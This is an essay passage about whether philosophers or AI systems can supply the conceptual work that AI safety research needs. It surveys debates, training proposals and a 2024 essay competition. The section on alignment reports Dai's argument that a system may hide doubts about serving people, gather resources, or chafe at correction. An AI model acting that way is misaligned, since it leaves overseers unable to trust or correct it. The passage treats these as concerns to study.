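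Everyone would take a reasoning test first, so the organisers could compare philosophers and technical researchers of similar ability. As a standard rule of thumb, a trial needs roughly 16 ÷ *d*² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* standard deviations. For a difference of 0.48, like the one on the GRE verbal test, that is about 70 people in each group.

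Even if the philosophers clearly did better, their training might not be the cause. A second experiment could settle this for short courses by randomly assigning technical researchers to 60 hours of ethics and conceptual analysis or 60 hours of something else useful, then giving both groups a new version of the task. Few students would accept random assignment to a major, but many researchers might accept it for a free course. By the rule of thumb, detecting a difference of 0.35 would take about 130 people per group. If everyone also did the task beforehand, and those scores had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, about half as many people would be enough, because the organisers could adjust for much of the variation between people. Applicants who narrowly missed a place at MATS would be an obvious group to ask.

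If the course brought engineers up to the philosophers' level, teaching it would probably be cheaper than recruiting. If the course had no effect, the philosophers' advantage might come from selection or from many years of study, and either way the field would have to recruit people who already had the skill.

Companies also usually decide whether to add a philosopher to a team of engineers, rather than which of the two should do the whole job. The trial should therefore compare philosopher-engineer pairs with pairs of engineers. A philosopher who writes worse rules alone might still improve an engineer's rules by asking what a word means.

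Paying 140 people for the first comparison would cost $70,000 at an assumed $100 an hour, including an extra hour per person for the reasoning test and the marking. That is about a twentieth of the grant that supported the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship, though preparing and grading the task would add to the cost. A half-day task would provide little evidence of whether someone can find a problem that nobody has noticed, which is what Dai most wanted from philosophers. To test that, a funder would have to follow people for years.

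## Whether AI systems could supply the missing work

If AI systems could do the philosophy that AI safety needs, the shortage of philosophers would last only until those systems were good enough. In a 2025 debate with Wei Dai, Elliott Thornley gave this as his main reason for not treating unsolved philosophy as grounds to slow AI development. Dai replied that relying on AI would be enormously risky unless somebody first works out how to do philosophy well, or builds systems that reach correct conclusions by themselves.

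### Mapping the arguments

Thornley expects that successful alignment would probably produce a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views of its own that it wants to act on. People could ask it, say, whether a chatbot lies when it writes a misleading advertisement for a client. The assistant would list the possible answers, show that they are mutually exclusive and exhaustive, and give the most serious objections to each, the replies, the objections to the replies, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers on one small part of this work. They also make mistakes, so their successors can't fully trust even that part, and checking it takes almost as long as producing it.

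Dai answered that the map grows exponentially. If every argument attracts three replies worth considering, the first three levels of replies contain 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 arguments, which someone who spends ten minutes on each can read in a day. Ten levels contain 88,572, or about eight years of full-time reading. If the assistant dropped the weakest of every three replies, ten levels would contain only 2,046 arguments, or about nine weeks' reading. But it might drop a reply that matters. If one particular line of ten replies settles the question, and the assistant correctly keeps each of them 95% of the time, it keeps the whole line only about 60% of the time.

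Dai worries that AI systems may lack the judgement to choose which lines of inquiry to pursue. Even a good survey of the arguments might not resolve many questions, since philosophers who have read the same literature often disagree about what follows from it. If AI also speeds up technological development, urgent philosophical questions will arise faster than people can read about them, so many people will be tempted to let the AI answer them. Those who draw their own conclusions could easily get them wrong, even with the AI's help.

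Thornley's assistant would be useful long before its map was complete. A company that has to define lying by next month would gain a lot from the first three levels. But Dai is mostly concerned with a later stage, when an aligned system far more capable than people has to make many important decisions quickly. These include which alliances to join, how to modify itself, and whether to grant a request that may harm the user by the user's own standards. The system couldn't always stop to ask the user, who might not be good at philosophy anyway. A map of the arguments helps only if people have time to read it, and Thornley hasn't shown that they will.

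### Why philosophy is hard to check

Philosophers have no test comparable to running a piece of code to see if it works, or having a computer check each step of a formal proof. An AI system that adopted a mistaken morality might never encounter anything that corrected it, whereas one that decided that 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at practical tasks.

Logic can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers usually disagree about the premises. To be sure that an argument is good, you have to know that every objection to it has an adequate reply. Similarly, checking that a chess move is the best one is as hard as finding it, because you have to consider every answer to it. One participant in a discussion of Dai's views objected that if the only support for a claim is that somebody has tried all the alternatives, nobody has learned much to build on. If that is true, the prospects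 for AI philosophy are worse, because it suggests that a longer list of arguments isn't progress.

Developers can improve a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed, but only if they can tell which ones succeeded. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are right, and a set of software tests accepts 90% of the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. The tests then accept 90 right programs and nine wrong ones. Now suppose the model writes 1,000 philosophical arguments, of which 100 are good, and a human judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The judge then accepts 90 good arguments and 270 bad ones. Three quarters of the rewards go to bad arguments that sound good, and further training makes the model better at producing them.

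Some evidence of this gap appeared in 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It was much better than its predecessor in subjects with clear answers, such as calculus and chemistry, but improved much less in writing and was slightly worse at personal writing. Far better models have since replaced it, but their developers still have to decide what to reward. Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025, before he joined Anthropic, that conceptual safety research would be harder to hand over to AI than experimental research because its results are harder for people to evaluate.

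Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. If he is right, methods that automate the other sciences might automate philosophy too. Dai replies that people have usable explicit accounts of how mathematics and natural science work, including Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of prediction that MIRI discussed, but nothing comparable for philosophy. A developer's ability to tell good work from bad probably matters more here than whether philosophy is a science, since mathematicians can judge work by its proofs without needing experiments.

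### Proposals for training AI philosophers

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, put the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks such systems would probably get closer to the right answers than people do, even if they fell short. One of his reasons is that people can do philosophy because evolution, in selecting for reproduction, also gave them a general ability to reason, so training AI for general intelligence might make it able to do philosophy too.

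He rated current models below doctoral students in philosophy but above most undergraduates. This was his impression rather than a test result, and it is weak evidence of whether the models could do original work. An undergraduate who had read everything would be very useful to someone drafting rules for an AI assistant, but probably wouldn't find a problem that nobody had noticed.

Bentham's Bulldog also describes an "escalating ladder". Human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, without marking them down for reaching unwelcome conclusions. The developers use the grades to train a somewhat better system, which grades the next one, and so on. The idea depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. This is plausible for the first step, since many philosophers who could not have written Derek Parfit's books can tell that they are good, but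 it is much less certain ten steps later. Forethought, a research organisation, interviewed the blogger under his real name, Matthew Adelstein, and reports that the interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that this kind of self-evaluation works well enough. They also discussed how graders could lock in something mediocre by rejecting moral conclusions that seem weird to people.

Carl Shulman's proposal avoids the need to grade philosophy. Developers would train several highly capable systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields like mathematics and forecasting, and then put the philosophical questions to whichever did best. But two systems could make identical forecasts even if only one gave moral weight to animal suffering, so forecasting tests would not reveal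 that difference.

Shulman's proposal therefore looks better suited to some philosophical questions than others. A researcher in another exchange distinguished "weak" philosophical competence, skill at questions with factual answers that nobody can yet test, from "strong" competence, which also covers questions such as what makes anything right. Weak competence would include judging whether a planned AI system would do something its makers later regarded as terrible. Developers could train AI for weak competence in simplified settings where they already know the answer. If that worked, AI could help a lot with conceptual research on how to build safe systems, but much less with deciding what those systems should value.

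### The 2024 essay competition

In 2024, Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* invited philosophers and others to suggest how to automate their work. It offered $25,000 in prizes, less than 2% of the grant that supported the Center for AI Safety's philosophy fellowship. According to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, only one of the 90 entries was obviously written by a language model. The judges reduced the first prize from the planned $10,000 to $7,000. They gave three other winners between $3,000 and $6,000 each, and ten runners-up $500 each.

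Rudolf Laine won first prize for essays that connect wisdom with stored experience. He distinguished two ways of solving a problem: searching through options on the spot, and drawing on past data and computation, as a craftsman does when following an inherited method. Language models are products of the second process. David Manley, a philosopher on the panel, objected that following an inherited practice is wise only if you understand why it makes sense to follow it. He didn't want people to trust apparently deep insights from a system that couldn't show its reasoning. Oscar Delaney, a runner-up, raised the same concern and argued against making AI "wise" at all. He preferred systems that reason carefully in ways people can check.

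Thane Ruthenis, who came second, defined philosophy as finding new ways to divide reality into parts that people can study separately. Two of the judges thought this captured only part of what philosophers do. The philosopher Bradford Saad recognised many of the essay's ideas from forums like LessWrong, and said he would otherwise have greatly overestimated its originality. In 2023, forum veterans had called one of the Center fellows' ideas old but couldn't say where they had seen it.

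Chris Leong, later an ERA fellow, compared several ways of training wise systems and favoured having a model imitate people whom its developers consider wise. Choosing those people is itself a value specification problem. Gabriel Recchia made the most practical of the main winning proposals, which was to build datasets for skills such as spotting errors and misleading statements. This requires no access to unpublished models and little experience of machine learning. Saad liked that philosophers could already help with the work.

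Two runners-up had ideas similar to Thornley's map a year before he described it. Richard Yetter Chappell proposed using AI to map the philosophical literature and show which objections nobody had answered, so that philosophers could get credit for filling the gaps. Maximilian Noichl built a small working version for the philosophy of AI. Another judge, Linh Chi Nguyen, thought Chappell's idea would improve philosophy but wasn't especially relevant to making advanced AI go well.

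Nguyen also worried about an essay in which Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel proposed training models to combine premises from different contexts. She guessed that the benefit to philosophy wouldn't justify the resulting advance in dangerous capabilities. Anyone who hopes to make AI better at philosophy first faces this problem, because drawing out the consequences of scattered facts is useful for planning a cyberattack as well as for ethics.

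### Whether alignment would get in the way

Dai has since described another obstacle, which is that the training that makes a system aligned may also make it worse at philosophy. Because nobody knows what values are or whether moral truths exist independently of what people want, he argues, a competent philosopher, human or AI, should be uncertain about both. But a system that takes seriously the possibility of independent moral truths can't be sure that it ought to do what people want, since people may be wrong. It might reasonably decide to collect resources and keep its options open until it knew more, as Dai thinks a competent person in its position should.

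Developers don't want a system to reason its way to that conclusion. If they penalise it for doubting that it should serve people, Dai expects one of several distortions:

- The system adopts the view that there are no independent moral truths, because that fits best with being sure of its instructions, and suppresses any reasoning that casts doubt on it.
- It says it is uncertain about morality in general but never applies this to its own values.
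- It concludes that it shouldn't be certain about serving people, and hides this.

Dai sees a similar conflict with corrigibility. A system that understood strategy and philosophy better than its overseers would often have to accept correction from people who were wrong about very important matters, and it is hard to see what would justify this to the system. Anthropic's rule that Claude shouldn't undermine human oversight is an example of this conflict.

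One reader suggested dividing the work among separate systems. One system would do philosophy without a sense of itself as an agent, another would use its results to plan on behalf of people, and others would follow instructions. He wasn't sure this would remove the conflict. It may only move it to the second system, which would have to decide what to do if the first reported that people's instructions were probably immoral. Still, the division seems to help with training, because developers wouldn't have to penalize the philosophical system for reaching conclusions they wouldn't want it to act on.

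The conflict is also less sharp than Dai suggests. A person can doubt that the law is always right and still think that judges should apply it, because it would be worse if every judge followed their own philosophy. A system that was uncertain about ethics could accept correction for a similar reason, particularly if it knew its own training might have gone wrong. Dai's argument does show that a philosopher would have to check whether a system holds this view for good reasons or has only learned to say so.

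In 2026 Dai and Forethought discussed whether AI systems' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. They also asked whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical answers, or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Elsewhere Dai suggests that agreement on how to reflect about values needs at least some breakthrough in metaphilosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that metaphilosophy may take several decades to solve, judging by comparable fields such as metaethics. If that is right, neither AI assistants nor a few dozen more philosophers will solve it in time without a long pause in AI development. Designing good institutions would be a more modest goal, and would need political scientists and lawyers as well as philosophers.

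### If AI automates the experiments first

AI systems have made faster progress on technical safety work. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI researchers had mitigated all ten failures it set as targets. For seven of the failures, 28 human researchers had also offered ideas, and the AI researchers' best methods did better. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison between AI and people, so it isn't evidence that the systems could replace those researchers. But the result fits what Carlsmith expected. Once someone has decided what should count as a failure, a researcher can measure whether it has become rarer, so an AI system can try many methods and keep the ones that work.

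How scarce philosophers are depends heavily on which of the two kinds of work AI takes over first. Suppose a safety project needs ten weeks of conceptual work followed by 90 weeks of experiments, and AI does any work it takes over in a tenth of the time. The last column shows how much sooner the project would finish if extra philosophers then halved the time spent on conceptual work.

| AI speeds up | Conceptual work | Experiments | Total | Time saved by extra philosophers |
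|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 weeks | 90 weeks | 100 weeks | 5% |
| Experiments only | 10 weeks | 9 weeks | 19 weeks | 26% |
| Philosophy only | 1 week | 90 weeks | 91 weeks | Under 1% |
| Both | 1 week | 9 weeks | 10 weeks | 5% |

If AI automates experiments first, philosophers become about five times as useful to the project, even though it involves the same amount of philosophy. Employers who told MATS that Connectors would become more valuable expected something similar. Dai has a further reason to worry about this order, because on his account faster experiments remove the legible problems, the ones leaders can see, which may lead companies to release systems before anyone has dealt with the rest.

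If AI automates philosophy before technical research, the field should spend its money on technical researchers. This looks like the least likely order, because models are much easier to train on work that developers can check.

The row for "both" probably underestimates the time philosophy would take, because it leaves out checking. If people need three weeks to check the AI's conceptual work but can rely on automatic tests for the experiments, the project takes 13 weeks, and checking the philosophy takes up nearly a quarter of that time. The checkers would have to recognise clever bad arguments, and companies that had stopped employing philosophers some years earlier couldn't easily find out who was good at that.

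Even the plans for AI philosophers require human philosophers at first. The escalating ladder starts with philosophers who grade the first system, and Recchia's datasets need people to label the errors. If a developer wanted 10,000 arguments graded, and two philosophers each spent half an hour on every argument, the grading would take 10,000 hours, or a year's work for five to six people. Samuel Elgin's contract work, testing a model on moral dilemmas, is close to this job. Grading requires skill with arguments and very little programming, so a developer could recruit from the many people with philosophy doctorates who are looking for work and have never studied machine learning.
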